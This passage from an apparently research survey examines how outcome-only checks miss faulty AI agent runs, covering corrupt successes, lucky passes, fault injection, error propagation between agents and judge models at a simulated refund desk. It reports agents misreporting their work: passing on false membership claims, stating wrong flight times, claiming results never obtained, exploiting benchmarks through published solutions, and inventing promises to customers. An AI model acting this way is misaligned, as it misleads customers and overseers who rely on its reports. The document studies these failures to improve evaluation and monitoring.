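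- *Policy compliance*: the agent's actions follow the company's rules.
- *Policy faithfulness*: what the agent says about those rules is true.
- *Execution consistency*: what the agent says it did matches what it actually did.
- *Data faithfulness*: the prices, dates and other details it reports match the tools' results.

A successful run counts as corrupt if it fails any of these six pass-or-fail conditions, so minor violations count as much as serious ones. The rates cover more than broken company rules, because a run is also corrupt if the agent ignores the customer's stated wishes or leaves a direct question unanswered.

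| Domain and agent | Tasks passed | Passed with no violation | Corrupt share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the retail tasks, the stricter score changes the ranking. Mistral beats Kimi by 7 percentage points on the ordinary score but trails it by 11 when corrupt successes don't count. The airline ranking stays the same. The stricter score also makes the agents look much less consistent. GPT-5 passed 58% of the retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% on all four without a violation.

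GPT-5 was also the judge. It read the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript of each run. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124 (about 95%), which is good evidence that most of the reported violations were real. This check doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, so the true rates could be higher. It also doesn't show whether GPT-5 was more lenient with its own runs, which had the lowest rate of corrupt success.

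In one confirmed case, a customer who wanted compensation for a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5, acting as the agent, looked up the account, which listed the membership as "regular". It then transferred the case to a human employee with a summary that described the customer as a Gold member. The run got full marks because the check required only that the agent look up the account and leave the database unchanged. The employee could easily have paid compensation that the customer was not entitled to.

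In another case, Kimi changed a booking to the correct flights but told the customer that one of them left at 5 p.m., when it actually left at 11 p.m. The database was correct, but the customer could have waited six hours at the airport.

In both cases, the error was still present at the end of the run, in a message the check did not examine, so it went unobserved rather than failing to propagate. False statements about policy or data made up 35% of the violations in GPT-5's corrupt airline runs, 65% in Kimi's and 55% in Mistral's. Much of what Cao and colleagues found is therefore probably due to weak oracles, which an evaluator could address by also checking what the agent told people.

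Some runs passed by accident because of how the benchmark worked. In one task, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a ticket, but the rules allowed neither. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking for $186. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never had a chance to book.

The run passed because the database had not changed. The run would have failed if the agent had made the booking, even though the policy allowed new bookings and the task's written assertions prohibited only changes to the old one. The judge was still right to flag the run, because the agent had earlier tried to transfer the customer to a human after the customer explicitly refused. The judge also flagged the agent's unfulfilled promise to book, but the simulator caused that error.

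The rate also depends on which rules an evaluator enforces. *Willful Disobedience* reports that 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect τ²-bench scores (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. One rule prohibits writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Claude broke it in 128 of 140 runs, including ones that failed, though few customers would notice or care. Fan and colleagues, whose data include τ²-bench runs, tell the models that label steps not to penalise this behaviour. The same run could therefore count as a violation in one study and have no wrong steps in the other.

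### Lucky passes in coding runs

Coding agents usually have no detailed procedure to follow, so a checker needs another standard for good work. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compares each run with other successful runs on the same task. Across eight models on SWE-bench Verified, 47 tasks had enough successful runs for this comparison, with 1,136 passing runs in total. The paper classes 122 of these (10.7%) as "lucky passes".

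Their method has four steps:

1. A program labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). Reading a file before any edit is exploration, for example, but reading it again after editing it is verification.
2. It merges several passing runs on the same task into a branching map of known solutions. The run it is scoring is never part of the map.
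3. It gives the run a score from 0 to 100. Half of the score depends equally on how much of the best-matching route the agent covered and how steadily it moved forward without backtracking or blind retries. Another 40% depends on how closely its actions and their order match the map. The last 10 points are for passing.
4. Passing runs that score below 47 are lucky, and those that score 70 or more are "ideal". The rest are "solid".

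Sahoo and colleagues set the cut-off of 47 by taking the threshold that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, rounding it up and applying it to a slightly different score. They did not base it on a judgement about what makes a run faulty, so a "lucky pass" is roughly a run that passed but looks like one that fails. Human annotators helped check the labels for individual actions, but the researchers did not report a similar check of which runs were lucky. When they rebuilt the maps from different sets of passing runs, the lucky share fell to 8.3%.

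A program also sorted the lucky passes into five types, only some of which clearly involve a fault.

| Type | Runs | What the agent did | Does it involve a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Kept trying until something worked | Often, though the agent may have repaired it |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Made a partial fix that the tests accepted | Yes, if the fix really is incomplete |
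| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a quick fix without testing it | Only if the agent was supposed to test |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | Found a different solution that works | Probably not |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Searched for far longer than necessary | Wasteful, but not necessarily wrong |

Leaving out the 15 valid alternatives lowers the rate to 9.4%. Those runs scored badly largely because the map did not include their approach, which is a limitation of any comparison with known solutions.

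Retries and backtracking are poor evidence of a fault by themselves. Blind retries, in which the agent repeats much the same action after it fails, occurred in 46.0% of passing runs and 44.9% of failing ones. Regression loops, in which the agent returns to an earlier stage of the work, were also about equally common in both groups. They were much more common in ideal runs (47.6%) than in lucky ones (18.0%), perhaps because ideal runs were longer and more thorough. Lucky and ideal runs differed more clearly in how many steps they wasted on blind retries. Lucky runs that contained such retries wasted an average of 11.4 steps on them, compared with 2.7 in ideal runs.

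Programmers also work by trial and error. If an agent makes a wrong edit, sees a test fail and replaces the edit, it has made a fault and recovered from it. A search that finds nothing useful is not a fault. An evaluator may still prefer an agent that needs fewer attempts in order to reduce cost and risk, especially if the tests are expensive or the actions are hard to undo.

Some lucky passes may instead come from problems with the tests or the logs. One task, a fix to a popular Python library for web requests, accounts for 16 of the 122. Sahoo and colleagues describe two passing runs on this task in which the agent never edited the source code. GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching. Every SWE-bench task requires at least one test to go from failing to passing, so either that test passed for an unrelated reason or the log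 is missing an edit.

The share of passing runs that were lucky ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate, but 18.7% of its passes were lucky, and about half of those were quick fixes that it never tested. These differences are probably more informative than the overall average, which depends on the choice of the eight models and how often each one passed.

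### Reading benchmark logs

Another approach is to ask whether the agent deserved to pass. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) inspected the logs of 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. A program first searched each log for signs of a shortcut, such as looking up the published solution. A language model then judged the run, and a second model challenged its verdict.

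They class a pass as "unearned" if the agent got credit without doing what the task was meant to test. They call it deliberate exploitation only if evidence also shows how the agent exploited the benchmark, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. Some unearned passes involve only ordinary mistakes that the checker missed. One agent, for example, wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the required one. Another said that an article confirmed an artwork's place on a list, though the page it had opened contained only an introductory sentence.

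Luo and colleagues distinguish successful runs that contain faulty steps from lucky passes. An agent can reach a complete solution after many failed attempts and still deserve the pass, while an agent that copies a published solution may work quickly and neatly without showing that it can solve the problem.

Human readers can disagree even when they use the same definitions. Two of the researchers independently read 39 of the runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them. In the other five, the same researcher was always stricter. If each had inspected all the runs alone, they would probably have reported noticeably different rates.

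Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, wrote a checklist of expected steps for each of 15 GAIA questions and five new ones, then had a language model judge whether three agents had followed them. On the GAIA questions, o3-mini answered six correctly and GPT-4.1-mini answered five, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few questions. But on the checklists, which gave more weight to more important steps, o3-mini scored only 44% while GPT-4.1-mini scored 70%. Their accuracy did not reflect this much larger difference in how they worked.

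One of the new questions asked for the total points scored by older drivers in a particular Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 got the right answer but lost marks for adding the points itself instead of running code, while GPT-4.1-mini followed the checklist almost perfectly and got the answer wrong. Whether adding without code counts as a fault depends on what the checklist's author chose to require. Gritta and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the steps that matter more in a given application, which is sensible but makes scores from different applications harder to compare.

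### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The studies would probably describe even a single run differently, so their results are hard to average into one estimate of how many successful runs are faulty. An example is the earlier run in which the agent refunds the $60 kettle without checking the delivery date, and the customer turns out to be entitled to the money.

Fan and colleagues would probably label two of the five steps wrong, the refund and the reply, because both depend on the missing check. Cao and colleagues would count one corrupt success, and would still count only one if the agent had also lied to the customer. Sahoo and colleagues' method, if adapted to refunds, would compare the run with other successful refunds. If the agents in those runs had also skipped the check, the map would not include it and the run could get a high score. Luo and colleagues treat a pass as legitimate unless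 they find evidence against it, so their verdict might depend on whether the task was meant to test the eligibility check.

The studies also used different models and tasks, and their judges missed unknown numbers of faults. A weighted average of their results would not correct these problems. For a useful comparison, several of these methods would need to score the same runs, and people would need to read a sample of the runs each method accepted and flagged.

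The masking rate, or how often an outcome check misses a fault, is the share of faulty runs that pass. Calculating it requires counting faulty runs among the failures as well as the passes, but these studies mostly report only the share of passing runs that are faulty. Both rates can be calculated for the physics solutions, because all 83 solutions with wrong answers also contained an error. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. Those 24 make up 22% of the 107 solutions with an error.

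The share of passing runs that contain a mistake can be much lower than the share of faulty runs that pass. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds, one per run, and makes a mistake in ten of them. If nine of those ten runs pass, along with the other 990, fewer than 1% of the passing runs are faulty, but the outcome check has missed 90% of the faulty runs.

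## How far an error travels through a run

Counting the mistakes in finished runs can't show what difference each one made, because nobody knows how the run would have gone without it. To estimate that difference, experimenters use fault injection: they plant one deliberate fault, let the agent carry on, and compare the result with a clean run of the same task. The measured effect ranges from almost nothing to the loss of most tasks the agent would otherwise have solved, depending on the fault, the agent and the scoring method.

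### Replaying a run with one change

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and makes this comparison in four steps.

1. It runs the agent normally and saves every tool response, together with the tool's name, the arguments and the position of the call.
2. It runs the agent again on the same task. When the agent repeats a call from the first run, the program returns the saved response, except at one chosen call, where it returns an altered one.
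3. Once the agent departs from the first run, its new calls go to the real tools.
4. The developer can then add a safeguard, such as an automatic retry, and run the agent a third time with the same fault.

The agent can react to the altered response. But in Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, a script continues regardless of the error, so the run can't recover.

Saved responses stop the tools from changing between the two runs, but the model may still make different choices. Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios, got identical verdicts and concluded that any difference between two runs comes from the fault. But in their own results, an agent based on Llama 3.3 with no safeguard passed 77 of the 120 scenarios in the main comparison and 72 of the same scenarios in a later experiment. A gap of a few scenarios between two agents or two safeguards could therefore be noise.

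The 120 scenarios cover 12 types of fault, and an agent passes by handling the fault properly, for instance by reporting that a tool failed. Five agents passed 92% of the scenarios in which a tool timed out, refused access or changed its format. They did equally well when a tool's output contained malicious content. But they passed only 95 of 200 attempts when the tool returned bad data without warning. In one of these scenarios, a user asks for India's current population, and the program replaces the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three agents reported the old number as current, while the other two noticed the year in the response.

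Retrying helped with only some of these faults. It raised the Llama agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but its score on out-of-date data went from 4 to 3. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise treating the pattern as a hypothesis. It is plausible because a timeout is easier to detect than wrong data. If the carrier's tracking tool times out, a refund agent receives no delivery date for the kettle. If the tool returns the toaster's date, the agent has to detect that the record is for the wrong item.

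### Recovering from a malformed call

An agent can usually tell that something went wrong with a malformed tool call, because the tool rejects it or the intended change doesn't happen. Recovery was still uncommon in the hardware-fault experiments by Rubey and colleagues. The flipped bits stayed in the model's weights for the whole run, so the agent had to recover using the same damaged model. Of their three benchmarks, only AgentDojo, which tests the security of tool-using agents, gave agents several turns to correct a mistake.

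| Model | Completed the task after a malformed call | Completed the task after a token storm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 0% |
| Granite 4.1-30B | 3.3% | 0% |

In a token storm, the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. The zeros partly result from a benchmark rule that ends the run when a turn contains no valid action.

Even perfect recovery would probably have left Qwen3.6-27B's figure well below 100%, because the undamaged model completed only 56% of the tasks in one comparison on AgentDojo.

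Across the benchmarks, the faults increased the number of output tokens by 38%. Most of this increase seems to come from breakdowns, although the study links it to recovery. Runs with token storms produced 96% of the extra tokens, and on AgentDojo none of those runs recovered.

Some of the damaged models made mistakes in fluent, well-formed calls, such as misreading a number or updating a transaction without reason. Neither the tool nor a format check would reject such a call.

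### One wrong argument in the first call

Gurram planted this quieter kind of fault, for example by replacing London with Manchester in the agent's first tool call. Gurram made the change after the agent had written the call, so the agent could recover only by noticing that the result was for the wrong city and calling the tool again.

Across all 1,085 pairs of runs, the fault raised the error rate by 22 percentage points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). In 351 of those pairs, neither run executed any tool, so the fault had nothing to corrupt. Without those pairs, the increase is about 33 points.

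In 376 pairs, the faulty run executed at least one call and none of its calls failed validation. The error rate in these pairs rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agent solved 277 of the tasks without the fault but failed 186 of those with it. Gurram treats this larger rise as descriptive, not causal, because the group is defined by what happened after the fault. For example, a pair would drop out if the agent spotted the wrong city and then retried with a badly formatted call.

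What counts as an error also affects these figures. Gurram scores each run with a fixed program, which requires four things:

- The agent called the required tools.
- The calls ran with the correct arguments.
- Any changes to stored data were correct.
- The answer contains the correct values, and the correct tool results support them.

A run therefore fails if the agent never repeats the corrupted call correctly, even if its answer is right. This scoring would fail the refund agent that tracked the toaster's parcel but still correctly paid $60. The 22 points measure whether agents recovered and could overstate how often the fault reached the answer.

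The breakdown of the failures suggests that the overstatement is small. Among the 286 pairs in which only the faulty run failed, the scoring program attributed 157 failures to wrong arguments. Of those runs, 135 also gave a wrong answer, and the other 22 gave an answer that passed despite the wrong call. In the other 129 failures, the agent left out a required call (48), refused the task (39), reported results it had never obtained (27) or failed in some other way (15).

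A firmer figure would require scoring both runs of every pair on the answer alone. Gurram used answer-only scoring for models whose logs kept only the final answers, but not for these pairs. Of 1,040 other runs that could be scored both ways, 49.4% passed on the answer alone and 41.5% passed the full check.

The tasks may explain why so few errors disappeared. When the task is to report London's temperature, the fault corrupts the requested value, and Manchester's temperature will usually be different. A refund decision depends only on whether the date is within the limit, so the same fault could much more easily leave the decision unchanged.

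The effect almost disappeared when language models judged the same pairs. By majority vote of three judges, the fault raised the error rate by only 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Under a simple text-matching rule, the error rate was 3.2 points lower with the fault than without it.

The judges compared each answer with a reference text that described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") but didn't give the correct temperature. They marked 67.2% of the clean answers wrong and 69.7% of the faulty ones. In the terms used earlier, the error often reached the answer, but the oracle failed to reveal it. An evaluator who saw only the judges' scores could have concluded that agents withstand this fault well. The result is weaker evidence of how judge models would perform with correct reference values.

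These effect sizes probably don't carry over to current agents. The seven models in the pairs are old, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini, and the prompt did not specify which parameters each tool accepts. When Gurram supplied that information in a separate test, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without a planted fault rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

### Whether the agent had seen the evidence

An agent that passes on a planted error may have ignored evidence against it, or it may never have seen any. He et al. argue that experimenters should distinguish these cases. A run in which the agent relies on the error shows that the error spread. It shows that the agent relied on the error despite contrary evidence only if that evidence appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used the error.

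Their experiments use more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They plant an error only in tasks the agent has already solved without one, and only after checking that the agent could discover the error with its ordinary tools.

In the test where an airline tool falsely reports a changed booking, agents relied on the report in 101 of 141 runs, or 72%. They had already seen that the booking was unchanged in only 17 of those 101 runs, or 12% of all runs. The 72% measures how far the error spread, and treating it as the rate at which agents disregarded evidence would overstate that rate about sixfold.

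Agents differed greatly in whether they looked at the booking. In all 29 of its runs, Luna, a version of GPT-5.6, saw the unchanged booking before it used the report, and it relied on the false report once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged booking in its 30 runs and relied on the false report every time.

In a paired test with four of the agents, He and colleagues removed an interface cue to reread the reservation. Agents then reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. How far an error travels therefore also depends partly on the tools, which a developer may find easier to change than the model.

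Agents often used a false value even when the record they saw contradicted it. Another fault moved a passenger's return flight to an earlier date that the outbound flight in the same record showed to be impossible. Agents used the wrong date in all 149 runs. When the fault changed the type of payment but left a contradictory payment identifier in the record, agents relied on the false type in 89 of 150 runs.

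The timing of the evidence also did not determine what the agent believed at the end. In 17 runs, the agent relied on the false booking report after the evidence had appeared, and in 14 of those it still endorsed the report when it finished. When the evidence appeared only after the agent had relied on the report, the agent had nearly always dropped the claim by the end. This difference doesn't show that late evidence works better, because the 17 runs include only agents that had already disregarded the evidence once and exclude those that heeded it early.

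He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separately whether the agent avoided using the error (prevention), whether it later stopped treating it as true (revision), and whether it undid its effects (repair).

### From one agent to the next

When several agents share a task, errors also travel in their messages. Yu and colleagues use measurements of each agent to try to predict how far an error will travel. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), resembles Hiller's error permeability, but it tracks the size of a change instead of the probability that an error gets through.

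They run the system with and without a planted error. A language model then compares the two versions of what each agent received and what it wrote, and scores the differences from 0 to 1 in four categories: factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task. For each agent, they fit two equations:

change in input = A × (changes in everything that reaches the agent)

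change in output = M × (change in input)

A describes how the planted error and other agents' altered messages combine in this agent's input, and M describes how strongly the agent responds. With four categories, both are tables of coefficients (matrices), so a factual error in the input can show up partly as invented content in the output. The researchers estimate non-negative coefficients by regression on one set of questions and test the predictions on another.

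A prediction starts from the measured change at the source and goes through the agents in order, using each agent's *predicted* output as input for the next. For the whole system, this gives

ŷ = C (I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) M B z.

Here z is the change at the source, B distributes it to the agents that receive it directly, and M now holds every agent's response. Each multiplication by W carries the change one message further and includes the next agent's response. I is the identity matrix, which keeps the direct effects, and L is the number of messages in the longest chain. C selects the output that counts as the final answer.

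In an invented example with one category of error, a planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.5. This agent passes on 0.8 of any change, so its output changes by 0.4. The second agent receives all of that change and passes on half, so its output changes by 0.2. The third agent receives all of the change in the second agent's output and half of the change in the first agent's, so its input changes by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. It also passes on half, so the final answer changes by 0.2, half of which came through the second agent and half directly from the first.

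Yu and colleagues compared REPA with a regression that goes straight from the source to the final output and ignores the agents in between.

| Model | Rank correlation: REPA | Rank correlation: direct regression | Average error: REPA | Average error: direct regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

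REPA was much better at ranking experimental conditions by how much an error changed the final output, with rank correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. It was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, and its average error was above 0.2, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. REPA may therefore help a developer decide which arrangement of agents to worry about, but it gives a poor estimate of how much an error will alter the output.

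REPA avoids part of the problem with multiplying permeabilities measured one module at a time. It estimates each agent's response from the changes that reached that agent in the working system, so its estimates can reflect some of what earlier agents filtered out.

However, its coefficients can't be negative, so a bigger change at the source never leads to a smaller predicted change at the end. Votes don't always work like that. If two of three agents have the right date, the third agent's error may not affect the result, no matter how large it is.

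The amount of change in the text also doesn't show whether the task failed, since an answer can change a good deal and remain correct, while a one-digit change can make it wrong. The scoring model received information about the planted error, which could have influenced the scores despite an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

The task results support the idea that the arrangement of agents matters. With the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same factual errors in the shared input, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the agents formed a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in rounds of feedback.

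### Working backwards from failures

Planted faults may differ from the mistakes agents make on their own. Wang and colleagues instead studied natural mistakes, tracing 95 failed runs back to their origins. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued as before. One verification agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

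In 34 runs, an agent or the system responded to a problem, usually by replanning or retrying. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form.

These findings look much bleaker than the experiments with planted faults, partly because the study included only failed runs. An agent that notices and repairs an error will often pass, which excludes its run from the study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 runs each contain one error and agents repair half of them. If 45 of the 50 repaired runs pass, along with 10 of the others, there are 45 failures, of which only five contain a repair. The repair rate would then be 11% among the failures and 82% among the passes, although the true rate is 50%.

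The definition of the fault lowers the figure further. Wang and colleagues record the earliest fault *whose consequences reach the failure*. If an agent had completely removed an error, that error normally could not have caused the failure, and they would have recorded a different one. The method therefore almost guarantees the finding that no response removed the wrong state. Agents did repair other mistakes in the same runs. In 11 runs, human labellers had put the decisive mistake earlier than the study did, and in most of these the agent had repaired that mistake before a different one led to the failure.

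Choosing the earliest fault also affects the 18% figure. Roughly a third of the runs in the study had a second, independent fault. Even if agents are equally likely to go wrong at any point, the first of two faults comes on average a third of the way through a run.

The tracing also depends on Claude, which read each run and filled in a 38-field record. Wang and colleagues have no figure for how often a human would agree with those records. Claude's choice of starting point for the error was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs, but in only 45% of those from the longer-running system. The two labels have slightly different definitions, so they needn't always match. Still, a person or model that knows a run failed may find evidence against an error more obvious than it was at the time. The 72% is best read as the share of failures in which a well-informed reader could find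 a warning.

Some of the failures may not have come from the agents' errors. In 55% of the 29 runs from the longer-running system, the software around the agents supplied a final answer that no agent had written. A wider search of the logs linked nearly all such endings to a content filter that had stopped the agent in charge. Some of these runs might have failed anyway, but nobody can tell whether the agents would have corrected themselves in the remaining steps.

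A sample that includes both passes and failures is more informative about how often agents recover. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,259 such runs by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models proposed labels for the errors, and human researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. The share ranged from 46% to 66% among the three agents doing desktop tasks and was 33% for the agent doing web tasks. The web agent's logs had no screenshots, so the researchers may have been unable to confirm some of its recoveries.

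A recovery, as the term is used here, requires the agent to notice its error. In 553 of the 725 cases, the agent showed signs of noticing: it acknowledged the problem or took a step clearly aimed at correcting it. In the other 172, the error went away as the agent carried on with the task. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps switching between two product pages when it already has enough information, and then picks the right product. If only the 553 cases count as recoveries, the recovery rate is 39%.

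Even that may be too optimistic for a refund desk. In one of the web runs, the agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and soon returned to the airline's site. A wrong delivery date is harder to notice than a misplaced word on the screen, because it looks like any other date. Most of the errors that Wang and colleagues traced were of this less visible kind and began in a plan or a belief.

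## What checks on the reply, the end state and the steps detect

Agents often miss their own errors, so a separate check has to catch them, and which errors it catches depends on what it examines. In the compiler experiment by Jahangirova and colleagues, checking earlier caught more errors from the same faults and inputs. Mohammadi's simulated refund desk allows a similar comparison for agents. One judge model reads only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and another reads every step of the same runs.

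### Six faults at a refund desk

The desk has seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and check eligibility. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount or, if the customer isn't eligible, escalate the case to a human. Its reply may state only what the tools' results support. Some requests should end in a full refund and some in a refund minus a restocking fee. The rest should be escalated because the customer is too late, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else or the shop has already refunded it. As in the kettle example, the refund tool pays whether or not the agent has checked eligibility.

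A program plants a fault by changing one step of a correct scripted run and repeating the run on a fresh copy of the desk, so the tools' responses are genuine.

| Fault | What the agent does in the altered run | Is the refund or escalation still right? | Does the reply change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Always | No |
| Invented argument | Asks for the policy on a product that doesn't exist | Always | No |
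| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without checking eligibility | Only for full-price refunds | No |
| Ignored result | Checks eligibility but refunds more than the authorised amount | Never | No |
| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating, and replies that it is looking into the request | Never | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply, such as that a courier will collect the item | Always | Yes |

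Mohammadi made 50 runs with each fault and added 100 clean ones, for 400 in total. A program planted every fault, so the labels are exact and required no human judgment. Each label records whether the run is faulty and, if so, which step went wrong and which clean run it came from.

### Flagging a fault without detecting it

The judge that read only the request and the reply was Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters. Its prompt included an instruction not to treat the missing steps as evidence of a fault. For each of the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, it still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults.

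This share of faulty runs that a judge flags is its *recall*, and here it is worthless as a measure of detection. For these four types, the judge received exactly the same text as for the clean counterparts, and it flagged the counterparts exactly as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the second rate from the first and calls the result *paired discrimination*:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the clean one. Pairs in which it flags both or neither count only toward n. With invented promises, for example, the judge flagged 25 of the 50 faulty runs, a recall of 50%, but it also flagged 17 of their clean counterparts. It flagged only the faulty run in ten pairs and only the clean run in two, so Δ is (10 − 2)/50, or 0.16.

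When the fault leaves the reply unchanged, the expected value of Δ is zero. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same text flags both runs or neither. A judge with some randomness may flag only one, but it is as likely to be the clean run as the faulty one. A better model would not help because the two replies are identical, just as a remainder of 3 after division by 4 doesn't show whether the program had computed 15 or 7.

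Recall varied from 34% to 76% because the judge flagged some kinds of reply more often than others. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 escalations of orders already refunded, but none of the 50 other escalations. The program had planted wrong-tool faults in every kind of request and ignored-result faults only in refunds with a restocking fee. The judge's recall was 34% on wrong-tool faults and 76% on ignored-result faults, although it detected neither. When Mohammadi repeated the test on the same text with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%. Δ was zero both times.

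The judge flagged 84% of the harmful faults, meaning those that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of the others. This gap is weak evidence that it could detect harmful faults, because more than half of its flags on them were on runs with unchanged replies. Subtracting the flag rates on clean counterparts leaves 39 percentage points for harmful faults and 5 for the others, and the 39 points come entirely from runs that stopped early.

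Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a smaller model, flagged 397 of the 400 runs when told to check every step, including all 100 clean ones. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was slightly below zero.

Checking such false alarms would be a lot of work for a shop. If 50 of every 1,000 runs were faulty, with the same mix of faults as in the experiment, the judge that reads only the reply would flag about 31 of the 50 and about 314 of the 950 clean runs. Fewer than one flag in ten would point to a real fault.

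### Reading every step

Mohammadi also gave the 14-billion-parameter model the full log and told it to check each step against the procedure, even when the final answer was correct. The model flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. Because the test included only 100 clean runs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, every 1,000 runs at the same shop would produce about 34 false alarms alongside roughly 43 correct flags.

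The judge model flagged only 9 of the 50 runs with invented promises. It caught all eight runs with a false sentence about a voucher given as an apology, but only one of the 42 runs with one of the other three false sentences. In one run it missed, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, although nothing else in the run mentioned a subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

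So the judge had all the evidence it needed to reject these promises but rarely compared the reply with that evidence. Its paired discrimination on them was 0.18, hardly better than the 0.16 of the judge that didn't see the steps. A majority vote of three attempts didn't help either. It tripled the time per run, and for 32 of the 42 promises the vote missed, none of the three attempts objected.

A fixed program can also do the checking. Mohammadi's program applies eight rules, such as "no refund without a passed eligibility check". It caught every invented argument, skipped check, ignored result and early stop, with no false alarms on the clean runs, but missed every use of the wrong tool and every invented promise. A ninth rule, requiring the script's exact order of steps, catches all the wrong-tool faults, but it also rejects 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other eight rules accept.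 In most of those 27, the agent had escalated the case more than once, and in 17 it had escalated without checking eligibility. Whether escalating without the check is a fault is debatable, because the procedure explicitly requires the check only before a payment.

Rules applied to the log can also catch unsupported answers. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent whose answer depended on a document it had never retrieved. Two judge models gave the answer scores of 0.85 or more, while a program that checked which documents the agent had opened gave it zero. This is a single case, but the check is easy to run wherever the log records every retrieval.

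### What the judge reads and what it is asked

The two judges had different instructions and read different material, so either difference could explain the gap between them. Mohammadi therefore published predictions for each of the four combinations of instructions and material, then tested all four with the 14-billion-parameter model. The test included every clean counterpart, 141 clean runs in total.

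| What the judge reads | What it is asked to do | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

No instruction helped the judge find faults that leave the reply unchanged unless it could also see the agent's steps. Given the steps, it found most of these faults even when asked only about the reply. It flagged all 100 refunds the agent made without a check or for the wrong amount, and 32 of the 50 invented arguments, but only 6 of the 50 wrong-tool faults. So the instruction to check each step mattered for faults that did not affect the refund.

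The refund faults may have been slightly too easy to detect. In 75 runs, the agent paid the full order total, but the reply still stated the smaller, authorised amount because the program had left the script's reply in place. A judge reading the steps could notice the mismatch. A real agent would probably report the amount it had paid. The mismatch can't explain the whole result, however, because the judge also flagged all 25 skipped checks in which the amounts agreed.

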